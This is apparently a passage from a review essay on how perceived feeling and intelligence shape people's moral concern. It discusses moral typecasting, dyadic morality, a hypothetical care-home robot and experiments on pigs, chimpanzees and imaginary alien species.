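If people perceive pain and social emotion as separate capacities, a single "experience" dimension could conceal which of them makes people reluctant to harm a being. In a rough comparison based on the 2007 loadings, reluctance to harm correlates at 0.86 to 0.87 with hunger, pain and fear, 0.78 with pride, 0.76 with embarrassment and 0.73 with joy. The same calculation gave about 0.77 for perceived thought. The correlations for pain and fear are slightly higher than those for the social emotions, but thirteen characters are far too few to establish a difference of 0.1. A robot that seemed proud or embarrassed but incapable of pain would provide a better test, but the 2007 study included no such character.

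If people perceive mind along a single dimension, the distinction between feeling and thinking matters much less. Anything that makes a being seem to have more mind, including signs of intelligence, might then raise its moral standing. People see animals with more perceived mind as less edible, which fits this view but also fits the view that only feeling matters.

The main studies that challenged the two-dimensional model, by Weisman, Malle, Tzelios and their colleagues, measured perceived minds without asking how wrong it would be to harm them, so they did not settle how the dimensions affect moral judgments. Weisman and colleagues speculate that people may also consider a victim's agency, for example by asking whether the victim provoked the attack, but they did not test this. Malle turned his results into a 20-item questionnaire. The HRI Scale Database's *Dimensions of Mind Perception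 (MMP35)* (2025) records no test of the questionnaire's validity, so it is unknown how well it predicts moral judgments.

Some results hold however many dimensions there are. Adult humans score high overall, and the machines and software in these studies score low on the capacities most closely tied to reluctance to harm. Hunger, pain and fear fall on the same dimension in both the two- and three-dimensional models. Agency is less stable, since remembering, reasoning and telling right from wrong can fall on different dimensions.

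## Theories of why perceived feeling should bring moral standing

The rating studies show at most that people are reluctant to harm beings they credit with feeling. The psychologist Kurt Gray and his co-authors have offered two theories of why, both based on the observation that a wrong usually involves two parties. Theft, for example, needs a thief and a victim, so taking money out of your own wallet isn't theft. Moral typecasting is a theory of how people see the two parties, and dyadic morality is a theory of what makes an act seem wrong to them. Both have implications for how people would treat a being that began to seem more intelligent, although neither is about intelligence.

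### Moral typecasting

The person who does the harm in a particular act is usually not the one who suffers it. Gray and Wegner propose that people carry these roles over from the act to the person, so that someone known for good or evil deeds seems less able to suffer, and a known victim seems less responsible, even in unrelated situations.

The 2007 survey gives this hypothesis little support, because characters who seemed good at planning also tended to seem capable of pain (the loadings imply a correlation of about 0.83). Gray and Wegner point out that rotating the survey's two axes by 45 degrees yields a dimension running from experience to agency, but this only redescribes the same ratings. Support for the hypothesis therefore has to come from experiments.

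In the most direct of these studies, participants read about two men, Michael and Jeffrey, who differed in one respect and then had the same accident. They judged which man felt more pain on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Michael") to 7 ("Definitely Jeffrey"), with 4 for "Can't decide". The two versions with a coffee accident had 50 and 42 participants, and the other two versions had 103 in total.

| What Jeffrey did | Accident | Average answer |
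|---|---|---|
| Led a walkout against a boss who planned to scrap green policies | Scalding coffee | 3.16 |
| Led a push for polluting policies and fired an employee who disagreed | Scalding coffee | 3.64 |
| Got Michael to leave a restaurant without paying | Scraped hands | 3.47 |
| Got Michael to book a particular set of flights | Scraped hands | 4.09 |

When Jeffrey took the lead in something good or bad, participants thought he felt less pain than Michael. When he took the lead over flights, they saw no difference in pain, although they thought he acted about as intentionally as in the restaurant. Gray and Wegner conclude that moral agency, rather than agency in general, lowers perceived feeling. If they are right, solving puzzles won't make a being seem less able to suffer unless it also makes the being seem morally responsible.

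This conclusion rests mainly on the comparison between the flights and the restaurant, which only just reached statistical significance. Gray and Wegner tried to confirm it by describing Michael as the determined chief executive of a software company and Jeffrey as a secret psychopath working in a nursing home. They asked 35 participants which of the two a murderer on the loose was more likely to kill, and the participants leaned towards Michael. But participants may just have thought a psychopath would be hard to murder, and judging that someone is a likely victim is different from judging that he matters morally.

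Typecasting also seems to work in reverse. After reading that Jeffrey was genetically less sensitive to pain than Michael, 78 participants held him slightly more responsible for a car theft they committed together. It is less clear that people keep the same role in later situations. In another experiment, Jeffrey planted cocaine in Michael's desk to get him fired, and 101 participants judged which man felt more pain when both later scraped their hands. Gray and Wegner report that participants chose Michael, but the average rating was only 0.27 from the midpoint, and it favors Michael only if the scale ran opposite to their description.

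### Saints who can take the pain

Gray and Wegner tested whether people with exceptionally good or bad moral records seem less sensitive to pain. They asked 38 participants to imagine fourteen people stepping barefoot on a piece of glass. The fourteen included Mother Teresa, Martin Luther King, Hitler, the serial killer Ted Bundy, several ordinary or merely famous people, an orphan, a rape victim and a man with Down's syndrome. Participants picked a cartoon face to show how much pain each person felt. The more blame or praise a person deserved, the less pain participants expected (*r* = −0.67 across the fourteen averages). The method used above for the 2007 survey gives a 95% interval from −0.89 to −0.22. The correlation remained when the researchers left out either the saints or the villains. They don't report the correlation with the orphan, the rape victim and the man with Down's syndrome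 left out, and these three may account for much of it.

In the best-known experiment, 82 people divided imaginary pills between pairs of people from a similar list. Half of the participants gave out pills that caused a few minutes of pain, and half gave out pills that caused pleasure. Bundy got the most pain, but Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama also got more pain and less pleasure than a schoolteacher and a radiology technician, while the orphan and the rape victim got the least pain and the most pleasure. The instructions reminded participants that some people might be more sensitive than others, so they may have relied on sensitivity more than they would have unprompted.

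One participant explained that the Dalai Lama, after everything he had achieved, could probably "take the pain". That remark is about endurance, and a person can think that the Dalai Lama would feel exactly what a schoolteacher feels but bear it better, or that he would volunteer for the extra pill. Other measures in the paper are ambiguous in the same way, such as judgments of how long people could keep a hand in ice water and how much torture they could withstand. The questions about coffee and scraped hands are better evidence because participants judged who felt more pain. Any differences on those questions are modest, between 0.27 and 0.84 of a point on a scale with three points either side of the middle.

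Only one of the experiments varied mental ability. Sixty people read about either Matthew, a grown man with a severe intellectual disability, or Chris, a man in his twenties who is fairly satisfied with his life. Participants held Matthew less responsible for the same acts and agreed more strongly that he could feel pain and pleasure (an average of 5.83 out of 7, against 4.28 for Chris). Nobody seriously doubts that an ordinary young man can feel pain, so Chris's score, barely above the midpoint, can't be a literal answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that people credit less intelligent humans with more feeling. Participants may have been expressing pity for Matthew, or judging vulnerability rather than the capacity to feel.

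Gray and Wegner acknowledge that they asked for direct comparisons because some of the effects were harder to detect without them. Xiao, in *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, adds that the samples were too small and the studies relied on single questions. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, replicated Gray and Wegner's finding that people hold an adult more responsible for harming a baby than a baby for harming an adult. The two averages were 0.95 standard deviations apart, slightly more than in the original. However, almost any theory would predict this result, and it has no bearing on whether heroes and villains seem to feel less.

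### Do harmful people seem to have more agency?

Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, argue that typecasting is wrong about agency. They say Gray and Wegner relied too heavily on questions about intention, blame and praise, because a person can be blamed for acting thoughtlessly or on impulse, which takes little planning or self-control. Khamitov and his colleagues instead asked about the seven agency capacities from the 2007 survey. In their first study, 60 Americans read about a man called John and rated him on scales from 1 to 7.

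| What John does | Agency | Moral standing |
|---|---|---|
| Mugs people at night and cheats on his girlfriend | 3.35 | 4.02 |
| Works in retail | 5.06 | 5.89 |
| Gives people food and shelter and is loyal to his girlfriend | 5.95 | 6.12 |

The mugger scored much lower on agency than the shop worker, contrary to the idea that doing evil makes someone seem more of an agent. Khamitov and colleagues found that harmfulness lowered perceived agency in all six of their studies, including one about a cigarette company. They explain this as *dehumanization*, the denial of human qualities to others. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020) reports dehumanization of harmful robots as well.

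A defender of typecasting could fairly reply that the agency scale covers telling right from wrong and controlling one's impulses, so a mugger should score low on it whatever role people cast him in. People may still blame him fully, which is what Gray and Wegner meant by moral agency. Khamitov and colleagues also tested only the claim about agency and didn't ask how much pain John could feel, so they haven't shown that people see wrongdoers as equally sensitive to pain.

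The ratings of moral standing are harder to reconcile with typecasting. Typecasting applies to good deeds as much as bad ones, so the charitable John should have had less standing than the shop worker. He had slightly more, though the difference was not significant. In another of the studies, a benevolent but unlikeable man and a likeable man who neither helped nor harmed anyone had almost identical standing (6.06 and 6.03). Yet people gave saints extra pain-causing pills. These results are compatible if people think saints can bear more pain but deserve just as much protection from it, in which case the pills are a poor measure of moral standing.

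Khamitov and colleagues also estimated that the mugger lost standing partly because people saw him as having less agency. This finding would fit the two-source hypothesis, since it implies that seeming more capable protects a person. But they varied how harmful the mugger was, not how capable he was, and people who despised him may have rated him lower on every trait.

### Dyadic morality

In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray and colleagues make a broader claim, that all moral judgment draws on a mental template of two minds, one that intends harm and one that suffers it. The argument from this template to moral standing has four steps:

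1. People understand a concept by comparing cases with a typical example, not by applying a definition.
2. The typical immoral act is one in which an intending agent makes someone suffer.
3. When people think an act is wrong, they therefore see someone suffering from it, even if no victim is apparent.
4. A being that seems unable to suffer can't be the victim, so people won't think that anyone can wrong it.

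Psychologists widely accept that concepts work through typical examples. Gray and Schein (2012), in *Two Minds Vs. Two Philosophies*, note that people picture a bird as small, feathered and able to fly, and that flightless penguins don't disprove this. But a penguin is still a bird, and by the same reasoning an act against a being that can't suffer could be an untypical wrong but still a wrong. The template gives a good reason to expect that suffering makes a victim more typical, but not to think that only suffering can make a being a victim.

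Harm does seem typical of immorality. When Gray and a colleague asked about 100 people from various cultures to name a morally wrong act, 51% gave murder, rape or some other deliberate injury. Another 19% said stealing, 10% cheating or lying and 7% adultery. But people asked for a single example will probably choose a serious wrong, and most serious wrongs could hurt somebody without all wrongs doing so.

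The most original part of the theory is the claim that people supply a missing victim, which Gray and colleagues call *dyadic completion*. They compare it to an optical illusion in which three notched circles make people see a triangle that isn't there. In one study, participants read about someone burning a flag and then rated either how painful it is to cut a finger or stub a toe, or how disgusting a glass of vinegar or a tin of sardines would be. Those who thought flag burning more immoral rated the injuries as more painful but not the foods as more disgusting, whereas a general bad mood should have affected both ratings. In another study, participants responded faster to "harmful" when it followed words such as "disloyal" and "impure" than to those words when they followed "harmful".

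The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues hold instead that loyalty, authority and purity are moral concerns in their own right. Their best-known case is incest between adult siblings who use contraception and enjoy it. Many people still call it wrong when they can no longer name a harm. Gray and colleagues answer that people might sense harm in the incest while admitting there is none, just as a visitor on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon can be terrified while knowing she is safe.

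This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. If a participant says that an act harms somebody, her answer supports the theory, but if she says that it harms nobody, her answer doesn't refute it, because she may sense harm anyway. Indirect measures, such as the ratings of stubbed toes, avoid this problem, but they show only that thinking about wrongness is associated with thinking about pain, not that the flag burner's critics had any victim in mind.

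To support the conclusion that beings without feeling can't be wronged, Gray and colleagues cite a survey in which people with higher psychopathy scores saw less experience in adults, children and animals. Other research has found psychopaths more willing to harm such beings. Unlike the 2007 survey, which compared only the characters being judged, this evidence also compares the people judging them. LaTourelle (2022), however, argues in *Murdering and Murderable Minds* that perceived mind can't explain intuitions about which killings are unjustifiable. His experiments included men, androids, bears and trees.

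Dyadic completion also complicates the evidence for the theory. If believing that an act is wrong makes people see suffering, they may credit a being with feeling because they already want to protect it. Küster and Swiderska (2020) report in *Seeing the mind of robots* that harming an artificial being makes people see more mind in it. Self-interest can also affect how much mind people see. Gray and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who had to eat beef jerky later attributed less mind to cows than those who had to eat cashews.

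### Four predictions about a cleverer robot

Imagine an experiment about Pell, a robot that carries meals around a care home. All participants read that Pell pulls back its arm when struck, and that its makers don't know whether it feels pain. Half also read that it solves chess problems set by residents and works out a new route whenever the lift breaks down. Everyone then rates, from 0 to 100, how capable of pain Pell is and how wrong it would be to break its arm for fun. Suppose the participants who don't read about chess and routes give average ratings of 30 for pain and 40 for wrongness, and each extra point of perceived pain adds 0.4 points of wrongness.

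If only experience counts, Pell's chess leaves perceived pain at 30 and wrongness at 40. This is the natural reading of dyadic morality, since a victim needs to suffer but doesn't need to be intelligent.

Under typecasting, the passage could lower Pell's standing. A robot that reasons so well might seem to know what it is doing and to deserve blame if it hurt a resident. Participants would then see it as more of a moral agent and less of a sufferer. If perceived pain dropped to 20, wrongness would drop by 10 × 0.4 = 4 points, to 36. But the experiment with the flights suggests that ordinary competence isn't enough to cause this shift. If participants admire Pell's chess without holding it responsible for anything, typecasting doesn't predict a fall.

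The two-source hypothesis implies a rise, because perceived agency adds standing of its own. If the passage raised perceived agency by 20 points, and each point were worth 0.3 points of wrongness, breaking Pell's arm would go from 40 to 46 with no change in perceived pain. (Sytsma and Machery tested the hypothesis on animals and imaginary species.)

The remaining possibility is that people take intelligence as a sign of feeling. They would have some reason to, since most of the good thinkers they know are people and animals that also feel. The loadings in the 2007 survey imply a correlation of about 0.90 between thought and pain. If participants assumed the same relationship held for Pell, and perceived pain rose by 15 points to 45, wrongness would rise by 15 × 0.4 = 6 points, even if they cared only about feeling.

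Gray and Schein discuss related research on how people attribute mental states. Arico and colleagues argue that simple cues, such as eyes or self-propelled movement, prompt people to attribute all kinds of mental states. Gray and Schein reply that people use such cues only to recognise that something has a mind, and can then judge its feelings and its thinking separately. Buckwalter and Phelan hold that people attribute whatever mental states fit a being's behaviour. On their account, pulling back an arm would be a better sign of pain than solving a chess problem, so the added passage might not increase perceived feeling.

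| View | Perceived pain | Wrongness of breaking Pell's arm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the passage is added | 30 | 40 |
| Only experience counts | 30 | 40 |
| Typecasting, if Pell seems morally responsible | 20 | 36 |
| Two-source hypothesis | 30 | 46 |
| People infer feeling from intelligence | 45 | 46 |

Both versions of the text give the same information about Pell's feelings, but readers can still draw different conclusions about them. Typecasting and the inference from intelligence both work by changing those conclusions. If an experimenter could fix participants' beliefs about Pell's pain, neither would change Pell's moral standing through perceived feeling, and a rise in standing would favour the two-source hypothesis.

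### Telling the predictions apart

The wrongness ratings alone can't distinguish the two-source hypothesis from the inference from intelligence, because both predict 46. The pain ratings could, but participants might adjust them to match a moral judgment they had already made. A stronger experiment would add versions in which the engineers have established that Pell feels nothing. If participants believe this and still object more to harming the cleverer Pell, its intelligence must affect their judgment in some way that doesn't depend on feeling. If the difference disappears, they had probably been inferring feeling from intelligence. The experimenters would have to check that participants believe the engineers, since some may think engineers can't know whether Pell feels anything.

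A fall in standing wouldn't establish typecasting either, because a very clever robot may look dangerous, and Khamitov and colleagues found that people give less standing to those who seem harmful. Another version could describe Pell refusing to help a visitor steal from a resident, which would make Pell more of a moral agent and, if anything, less of a threat. Typecasting implies that people would then think Pell less able to feel pain and would object less to breaking its arm.

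No change would be the hardest result to interpret. Some participants might infer more feeling from Pell's intelligence while others typecast it, and the effects could cancel out. The experiment might also be too small to detect a change. If wrongness ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experimenter needs about 270 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point rise, and about 610 for the 4-point fall in the typecasting example.

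People may also object more to breaking a clever robot because they assume it costs more, so every version should say that the home is about to scrap Pell and doesn't mind what happens to it.

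## Experiments with animals and imaginary species

Asking people about dogs and babies reveals little about whether intelligence affects moral standing, because people already know what they are like and can't easily imagine one trait changing on its own. Some psychologists have therefore made up species, usually from another planet, and told participants what these species can do and feel. Others have given participants new information about real animals, such as pigs and chimpanzees. In most of these experiments, people gave more moral standing to the more intelligent being. This counts against the prediction that intelligence makes no difference, but it fits both the two-source hypothesis and the idea that people take intelligence as a sign of feeling. Few of the experiments can tell these two explanations apart.

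### Lethal research on monkeys and aliens

Sytsma and Machery proposed the two-source hypothesis partly to explain why some philosophers follow Bentham and others Kant. They think each tradition reflects one of the two cues that ordinary people use. To test the hypothesis, they asked participants whether lethal experiments on different beings would be acceptable, and varied what the beings could think and feel.

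Theriault and Young report that the trait that mattered to participants depended on the victim. When the victims were monkeys, participants cared about experience but not agency, as the 2007 survey would suggest. When the victims were the population of a newly discovered alien race, participants objected more if the aliens had agency, but their capacity for experience made no difference. For a single alien, agency mattered again and experience had a small effect.

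The result for the alien race is good evidence for the two-source hypothesis. Telling participants whether the aliens could suffer didn't change their answers, as it should have if they objected to killing sophisticated aliens only because they assumed such aliens would suffer more. The main objection is that participants may not have believed the information, perhaps because they couldn't imagine a sophisticated species that feels nothing.

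The experiments provide weaker evidence about the effect of intelligence alone. Sytsma and Machery count a complex way of life as part of agency, so participants may have been objecting to the destruction of a culture. It is also unclear why agency made no difference for monkeys. Perhaps readers would not believe in a monkey much cleverer than usual, so the descriptions of monkeys could vary less in intelligence than those of aliens.

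Theriault and Young suggest how agency might give a being moral standing without any appeal to suffering. If a rational being complains of mistreatment, we owe it either a remedy or a good reason for refusing, but we can overrule a child who says that having to eat broccoli is mistreatment. They repeat Sytsma and Machery's example of the 1550–51 debate at Valladolid over whether the Spanish could rightfully enslave the Indians of the Americas. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that the Indians were uncivilised, Bartolomé de las Casas replied that they had sophisticated languages and their own rule of law, and neither man based his case on whether they could suffer.

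On this account, intelligence protects a being because an intelligent being has considered wishes, so it would give no extra protection to a being that had no wishes of its own or that wished to die. Theriault and Young mention the cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten and recommends its best cuts to the diners. One diner is disgusted and asks for a green salad, so he evidently doesn't think the cow's consent is enough to make eating it acceptable.

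### Harmfulness as a third cue

Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) argue in *Cruel nature* that psychologists had looked only at feeling and intelligence and had overlooked whether a being has a harmful or benevolent disposition. Their four studies, all about animals, supported the claim that harmfulness matters at least as much as feeling and intelligence. Participants gave less moral standing to animals with a harmful disposition, independently of how intelligent the animals were and how much they could feel, mainly out of concern for human welfare.

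According to the typecasting account, harmful beings lose standing because they seem less able to suffer. This can't explain the effect that Piazza and colleagues found, which is independent of how much people think the animal feels. They also report that an animal's harmful disposition mattered more than its harmful agency, whereas typecasting depends on seeing the animal as an agent. Their results suggest that people can think a dangerous animal suffers as much as a harmless one and still care less about it.

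A more intelligent predator may also seem more dangerous, as a very intelligent robot may, so experimenters who vary a species' intelligence do best to describe the species as harmless.

Piazza and Loughnan (2016) report in *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less* that people's views of an animal's intelligence and of its capacity to feel were highly correlated in the 2014 research. They treat the two as aspects of a single dimension of mind. So when participants read that an unfamiliar animal is clever, many of them probably assume that it also feels a good deal.

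### Trablans, tapirs and pigs

Piazza and Loughnan asked 59 Americans to imagine that scientists on an expedition to another planet had discovered a species called the trablans. Everyone read that trablans live in groups and eat plants. About half also read that they are intelligent and inquisitive, use tools, and can memorise sequences of patterns to get food. The others read that trablans are neither intelligent nor inquisitive and often fail to learn even simple rules. In the story, one of the scientists then suggests hunting and eating the trablans. The expedition has enough food, but eating them would make its supplies last longer.

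Participants answered five questions, such as whether eating the trablans would be morally wrong and whether they would do it themselves, on scales from 1 to 7. Moral standing averaged 5.17 for intelligent trablans and 3.73 for unintelligent ones. The difference is 0.84 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which is large for a few sentences of description. Of the participants who read about intelligent trablans, 94% voted against hunting them, compared with 61% of those who read about unintelligent ones. In a follow-up study, intelligence still had an effect when the researchers varied how badly the scientists needed food.

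The experiment rules out the prediction that intelligence lowers standing, at least for plant-eaters that do nothing to deserve blame. It can't distinguish the two-source hypothesis from the possibility that participants inferred feeling from intelligence, because the researchers asked how intelligent the trablans seemed but not how much they could suffer. The word "inquisitive" may also have suggested feeling, since a curious animal presumably wants things and may be bored or pleased.

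The researchers were mainly interested in what happens when participants eat the animal themselves. In their second study, 143 British people who ate pork read about pigs, tapirs or trablans. The text came from the Humane Society's page on pigs, with the animal's name changed, and compared the animal's intelligence favourably or unfavourably with a dog's. Participants then read that people farm the animal for meat (in the West, in Asia and South America, or on the distant planet) and treat it cruelly. They rated how bad and how guilty they would feel about eating it, how bad and how guilty they felt about its treatment, and how wrong it is to eat it.

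In the third study, 117 British pork eaters read either that pigs are cleverer than dogs or that dogs are cleverer. Some answered for themselves, and others for John, a dog owner whose favourite food is bacon and who comes across the information. The table gives the average scores for moral standing in both studies, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Animal | Whose view | Low intelligence | High intelligence | Difference (*d*) |
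|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trablans | Participant's own | 54.4 | 77.2 | 22.8 (1.06) |
| Tapirs | Participant's own | 62.2 | 78.3 | 16.1 (0.71) |
| Pigs, second study | Participant's own | 43.7 | 52.7 | 9.0 (0.38) |
| Pigs, third study | Participant's own | 33.5 | 42.9 | 9.5 (0.40) |
| Pigs, third study | John's | 29.3 | 59.6 | 30.3 (1.29) |

When participants gave their own view, neither of the rises for pigs was statistically significant, and Piazza and Loughnan conclude that people disregard the intelligence of animals they eat. In the second study, participants rated clever pigs at 5.55 out of 7 for intelligence, about the same as clever tapirs and trablans, so they seem to have accepted the information but given it little weight.

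Intelligence probably improves a pig's standing slightly, even among people who eat pork. The two studies gave almost the same estimate for pigs, and weighting each estimate by its precision gives a combined rise of about 9 points, with an interval from roughly 0 to 18. The second study also didn't find a significant difference between the effect for pigs and the effects for the other two animals. Its 95% interval for pigs runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 23, which includes the 16-point rise for tapirs.

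The comparison with John is statistically stronger, because the information affected predictions about him significantly more than it affected participants' own answers, and the same pattern appeared in another 168 people. But participants may have predicted that John would feel bad because the story seemed to lead to that ending, since he loves dogs and bacon and then learns that pigs are smarter than dogs. Faunalytics' *Meat Consumption, Moral Reasoning, And Age* summarises a similar study about cows. After reading that cows are highly intelligent, adults expected John to think it wrong to eat hamburgers but did not change their own minds. Children gave the same judgments for John as for themselves, perhaps because they have less practice at thinking of farm animals as food.

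Four of the five questions concern feeling bad or guilty, which makes the score a doubtful measure of moral standing. A person can believe that pigs matter a great deal and no longer feel guilty about eating them. Still, pigs scored far below tapirs and trablans when participants read identical descriptions of them as highly intelligent. If intelligence adds to a being's moral standing, as the two-source hypothesis implies, how much it adds seems to depend on what the person judging stands to lose by admitting it.

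### Why people put humans first

Most people would save a human before an animal. One explanation is that humans can think, plan and talk in ways that animals can't. If so, an animal with the same abilities should have an equal claim to being saved. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation with a series of dilemmas about whom to help.

In the first study, 250 Americans read about mentally impaired humans and chimpanzees who solve puzzles for scientists. Those with "lower mental capacity" acted on instinct and could not plan, judge right from wrong or feel grief. Those with "higher mental capacity" had some language and self-awareness and a basic sense of right and wrong, and could make simple plans and feel grief and guilt. Participants read that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities, and that all four kinds of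 being were equally able to feel pain and suffer. They then judged which of two individuals should get a life-saving medicine.

When the human and the chimpanzee both had higher capacity, 78% of participants favoured the human. Even when the chimpanzee had higher capacity than the human, 66% favoured the human and 14% favoured the chimpanzee. The researchers had excluded 41 people who, despite the instructions, rated the chimpanzees' mental capacities below those of the matching humans, so disbelief about the chimpanzees' abilities can't explain much of this preference.

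Capacity did matter within a species. When choosing between two chimpanzees, 48% favoured saving the one with higher capacity, less than 1% favoured saving the other, and 51% thought it equally right to save either. Between two humans, 32% favoured saving the one with higher capacity and 67% thought the two choices equally right. Caviola and colleagues point out that applying a standard more strictly to animals than to humans may itself be *speciesist*, meaning it gives some beings less moral weight merely because of their species.

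The chimpanzee comparison comes close to the experiment needed to separate the four predictions, because participants read that both animals could suffer equally and many still preferred to rescue the cleverer one. This favours the two-source hypothesis over the view that only the capacity for pain counts. However, the cleverer chimpanzee could also feel grief and guilt, so its experience was richer even if its pain was the same. Participants may also have thought that an animal that makes plans has more to lose by dying.

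The cleverer chimpanzee could also tell right from wrong to some extent. If people give less moral standing to beings that seem like moral agents, this ability should have made them less likely to prefer that chimpanzee, yet almost nobody preferred the other one. This effect, called typecasting, could still have reduced the preference for the cleverer chimpanzee, since the description changed several abilities at once.

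Caviola and colleagues then raised the abilities further, asking a second group of 253 Americans to compare humans and chimpanzees with abilities at an animal level, a normal human level and a level above any human's. On average across the dilemmas, 85% favoured the human when the human had greater abilities, and 70% did when the two were equal. When the chimpanzee had greater abilities, 53% favoured the human and 29% favoured the chimpanzee.

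Some philosophers argue that an individual's moral status depends on what is normal for its species. This would explain why people protect humans with severe cognitive disabilities more than clever chimpanzees. To test the idea, researchers described an alien species, the Atlans, to some of 559 participants. In one version, typical Atlans had language, culture and politics, and a few disabled Atlans had the abilities of a monkey. In another, typical Atlans had the abilities of a monkey, and a few were as capable as humans. Participants treated individual Atlans much the same in both versions, so the species norm seems to matter little.

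An individual's own abilities mattered more. People answered on a scale from 1 (definitely help the human) to 7 (definitely help the other individual), with 4 meaning they would flip a coin. When the human had only basic abilities, the average answers were as follows.

| The other individual | Basic abilities | Advanced abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Atlan from a typically advanced species | 3.02 | 4.03 |
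| Atlan from a typically basic species | 2.77 | 3.88 |
| Monkey | 1.86 | 2.80 |

Advanced abilities raised the answer by about one point in every row. That was enough to cancel the preference for the human over the Atlans, but monkeys started so much lower that they still fell well short. An Atlan with the abilities of a monkey also did better than an actual monkey, which is hard to explain by perceived mental capacity alone. Perhaps people place monkeys in a class of creatures they already rank below themselves but have no settled view of aliens.

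Caviola and colleagues conclude that species matters more than intelligence, though intelligence still counts. In further studies they varied who the rescuer was, asking, for example, whether a chimpanzee should feed trapped chimpanzees or trapped humans. Many participants thought everyone should put their own species first. Others tended to see humans as more valuable no matter who was choosing.

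### Ten aliens against eleven

Caviola's descriptions combine many abilities, so a preference for the cleverer chimpanzee could be due to its planning, its conscience or its grief. Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, instead varied small abilities, most of which scientists use as evidence that an animal is conscious. They ran three experiments with 652 English-speaking adults in total.

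In the first experiment, 50 participants read about eight pairs of alien species. The species in each pair differed in only two ways, both concerning the same aspect of the mind or body. For instance, both species could see and learn simple rules, but one could also tell very similar shades of red apart and learn to connect a flash of light with a treat that came a second later. Five pairs differed in an aspect of consciousness and three in size, appearance or biology.

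Participants then read that a fire had trapped a group from each species and that the scientists could save only one group. After choosing, they rated how true it was that each species is conscious, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers did not define "conscious", because they wanted to know what participants understood by it.

The numbers in the fire came from a *staircase*, a procedure in which each answer determines the next question. Suppose Geks can tell similar reds apart and Rubs can't. The first participant in a chain chooses whether to save ten Geks or ten Rubs. If she saves the Geks, the next participant chooses between ten Geks and eleven Rubs. If she saves the Rubs, he chooses between ten Geks and nine Rubs. The number of Rubs keeps moving up or down by one, while the Geks stay at ten. Eventually it should hover around the number, say fifteen, at which people are equally likely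 to save either group.

The first experiment used five chains of ten people for each pair. The table shows how much more conscious participants thought the species with the extra ability or feature was, and the average number of the other species at the end of the chains.

| What only one species could do or had | Extra perceived consciousness | Final number of the other species |
|---|---|---|
| Tell similar reds apart; connect a light with a later treat | 10.1 | 14.4 |
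| Choose a key for the next day; wait for fruit to ripen | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Recognise by touch a fruit known only by sight; use with one eye what the other had learned | 8.9 | 13.6 |
| DNA made of the same bases as human DNA; red blood | 9.9 | 13.6 |
| React to angry faces according to mood; put up with cold for sweeter berries | No reliable difference | 12.0 |
| Wipe off dirt seen in a mirror; hide when caught stealing | 17.2 | 11.6 |

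Size and appearance made almost no difference to whom participants saved. Of the six differences in the table, signs of self-awareness (last row) had the largest effect on perceived consciousness but the smallest effect on rescue. This would be surprising if people saved whoever seemed more conscious. The two measures correlated at 0.97 across the other seven pairs, and at 0.48 when self-awareness was included.

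Chains of ten are too short to show how many aliens balance ten others. A chain that ends at 14 has gone up seven times and down three, and might have kept climbing. The gap between 14.4 and 11.6 also amounts to about seven of the fifty participants choosing differently. Mazor and colleagues accept that the chains had probably not settled, and designed the other two experiments to check the result for self-awareness.

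### Longer chains

The second experiment had 212 participants in two chains of more than a hundred each. Each pair of species now differed in just one fact, and participants no longer read what scientists thought the fact meant. The researchers discarded the first ten numbers in each chain and averaged the rest.

| What only one species could do or had | Number of the other species that balanced ten |
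|---|---|
| Telling very similar objects apart | 16.2 |
| Connecting a light with a treat one second later | 14.6 |
| Wiping off dirt seen in a mirror | 12.6 |
| DNA made of the same building blocks as human DNA | 12.2 |
| Eyes side by side instead of one above the other | 11.1 |
| Red blood instead of yellow | 10.9 |
| Two limbs instead of five | 10.1 |
| Hiding when caught stealing | 9.7 |

The figure for the mirror is less certain than the others because the two chains had different averages, 13.6 and 11.5. Hiding raised perceived consciousness by 8 points but had no effect on rescue.

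The third experiment repeated the second with 390 new participants in three chains, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. Every difference except hiding and the number of limbs again gave a figure significantly above 10. As in the second experiment, the mirror test had the largest effect on perceived consciousness, but it affected rescue less than the ability to tell similar objects apart did. In both experiments, perceived consciousness and rescue correlated at 0.99 across the six pairs that did not involve self-awareness. Adding the mirror and hiding pairs reduced the correlation to 0.73 in the second experiment and 0.69 in the third.

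Figures only slightly above 10 mean very little. People who value the two species equally might still save the red-blooded aliens when the choice is ten against ten. At ten against eleven they would save the larger group, so the chain would alternate between 10 and 11 and average 10.5, although nobody had let an extra alien die because of blood colour. The 10.9 for red blood is not far above that, but the 16.2 for telling objects apart must come from people who were willing to lose several more lives.

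Mazor and colleagues say that participants valued the lives of aliens with better visual awareness about one and a half times as much as the lives of the other aliens. The staircase doesn't quite establish this, because it finds the ratio of group sizes at which half of the participants would save each group. That ratio could be about 1.6 because most participants agree on it, or because nearly half would always save the aliens with better visual awareness, however many others died, while many of the rest would save the larger group.

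### Why self-awareness counted for less

Kant's followers would expect self-awareness to matter more than the ability to tell two reds apart, so Mazor and colleagues see the results as closer to the views of Bentham and John Stuart Mill. But none of the eight pairs of alien species in the first experiment differed in whether they could suffer. Even in the pair about moods and cold, both species had good and bad moods, liked sweet berries and disliked the cold. They differed in how their feelings affected their behaviour, so the modest figure of 12.0 is no evidence that feeling matters little.

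Typecasting might explain the result for hiding. An alien that hides when someone catches it stealing seems to know that it has done wrong, which makes it more of a moral agent. It might also just seem sly. But both species steal, and neither explanation applies to the mirror, where the alien only washes its face. The mirror did raise an alien's claim to rescue, but by less than its effect on perceived consciousness would suggest.

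Participants may also have seen telling similar objects apart as a general advantage in perception and learning, whatever scientists take it to show. In the second and third experiments, they read only about what the aliens could do, and they may have thought that an alien that misses such differences is less intelligent. If so, the largest effect in the study came from something close to an intelligence cue, and it would fit the two-source hypothesis as well as it fits an inference about consciousness.

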